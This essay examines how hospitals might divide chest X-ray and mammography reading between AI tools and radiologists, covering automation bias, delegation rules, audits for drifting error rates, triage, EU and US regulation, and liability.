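*Beyond autonomy* (2026) argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors. Part of its evidence is that experts gave up correct judgements when an AI disagreed with them. This finding is a reason to distrust an AI working alone, since its errors can be persuasive, but an equally good reason to let some experts work without it.

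Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, prefers to monitor how radiologists work with AI over time. She told Knowable Magazine that if a radiologist accepts 99 of 100 results from an AI that is only 95% accurate, someone should talk to the radiologist. Such monitoring can detect whether a radiologist agrees with the AI too often or too rarely overall, but not which results the radiologist should have rejected.

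Another solution, from breast screening, is to use a fixed rule to compare two separate readings. Kocak and Cuocolo describe a simulation by Ng and colleagues on more than 280,000 mammography examinations. The AI counted as the second reader when it agreed with the first radiologist, and a second radiologist read the mammogram when it didn't. This cut second human readings by up to 87% while maintaining screening performance. No radiologist had to weigh the AI's advice, but if the AI and the first radiologist both miss the same tumour, the second radiologist who might have found it never reads the mammogram.

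In a second design, used in routine screening, two radiologists first read each examination, and an arbitrator then reviewed any that they had cleared but the AI had flagged. This additional review found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. The design saves no work because two radiologists still read every examination.

### What could go wrong in a hospital

When the AI decides alone, no physician checks for its mistakes. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year and gives 4,900 to the AI, expecting it to miss disease in 3% of them, or 147 patients. The rule for delegating cases already accounts for these errors. But if the error rate doubles after the hospital buys a new scanner, the hospital may not notice until patients come back with symptoms. To detect the change sooner, it could send a random tenth of the AI's cases to radiologists who don't know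 that the AI has cleared them. Among those 490 X-rays, the number of missed cases would rise from about 15 to about 29, which is enough to prompt an investigation. The audit would cost $4,900 a year at $10 per reading, but it wouldn't catch every error because radiologists also miss some cases.

A change in the patients can make the rule wrong even if the AI works as before. Suppose the share of patients with an opacity rises from 15% to 30% during a pneumonia outbreak. The odds of disease rise by a factor of 17/7, so a patient with a score of 3% now has a 7% probability of disease. In the invented example, the AI's errors in this group would cost $70 per case instead of $30. A physician with AI whose rates of missed disease and false alarms stayed the same would cost about $57, including her time, so the rule should now send these patients to her. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky point out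 that a designer can recalibrate the scores if the patients change slowly. But this requires recent cases with known answers, and the answers for automated cases are known only if those cases are audited.

Delegation also changes how often physicians should expect to find an abnormality in the cases they read. If 150 of 1,000 X-rays show an opacity and the AI handles 700 that include only 21 of those 150, the other 300 include 129. The pretest probability for the physician's cases is therefore 43% instead of 15%. If a suspicious reading has a likelihood ratio of 4 in these cases, it should raise the physician's estimate to 75%, but a physician who still assumes a pretest probability of 15% will reach only 41%.

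A physician who is sent only the cases the AI is unsure about still learns something from the AI, because she knows why those cases reached her. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment read the full mix of patients, so their results don't show how they would respond to a list of doubtful cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate how much knowing the mix matters for one fact-checking rule, under which the AI alone approves every statement it scores above 58%. They predict that people would judge 65.3% of the remaining statements correctly if they knew the new mix. A calculation that ignores the change in expectations gives 61.2%.

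When the AI reads a scan alone, the loss of contextual information is the hardest to repair, because a rule that uses only the AI's score can't identify the patient whose history contradicts the image. Suppose the AI gives a patient a 3% probability of disease, but her doctor knows something about her that is 20 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. If that fact is conditionally independent of the score, her probability is 38%. When a false alarm is half as bad as a missed diagnosis, follow-up is worthwhile above 33%, so she should have it, but a rule based on the AI's score alone would clear her. The doctor who orders the scan could be allowed to request a human reading. A hospital could also exclude scans on which the AI is known to be weak from AI-only reading. Kottler gives the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved.

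A more cautious hospital could let the AI decide only the order in which radiologists read images. Kocak and Cuocolo cite a simulation in which this cut the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes. The longest waits could grow, because a patient whom the AI wrongly classifies as healthy goes to the back of the queue, but a radiologist still reads that patient's image eventually.

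### Law and liability

The law in the United States and the European Union treats an AI that works alone differently from one that advises. The US exemption for decision-support software does not cover image analysis, so a hospital can't rely on it to let an AI read X-rays alone. The Food and Drug Administration has authorised some autonomous diagnosis, beginning in 2018 with IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina only for diabetic eye disease and refers patients with a positive result to an eye specialist. A chest X-ray can show many diseases, so declaring one normal without a radiologist is a much broader task.

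Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or override its output, and they must be made aware of automation bias. The oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy. The article does not expressly require a physician to check every diagnosis, so regular audits and the power to stop the software might satisfy it in some uses. These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices.

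According to RSNA, Rajpurkar and Topol suggest a further stage of approval, in which independent bodies certify how an AI performs within a hospital's actual workflow while the FDA continues to judge safety. This would suit rules that assign cases to the AI or the physician alone, because the same software can be safe as an adviser but unsafe when it clears patients by itself.

Liability may be the greater obstacle. Kocak and Cuocolo consider human oversight essential for managing legal responsibility, and a radiologist who signs a report is the obvious person to answer for it. If the AI alone clears a patient, someone else has to be responsible, such as the hospital or the developer. If a case goes to the radiologist alone and she misses an opacity that the AI had scored at 45%, the patient's lawyer will ask why the hospital hid the score from the radiologist. The hospital would have to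 argue that radiologists make more mistakes when they see such scores, and it would need evidence from its own radiologists.
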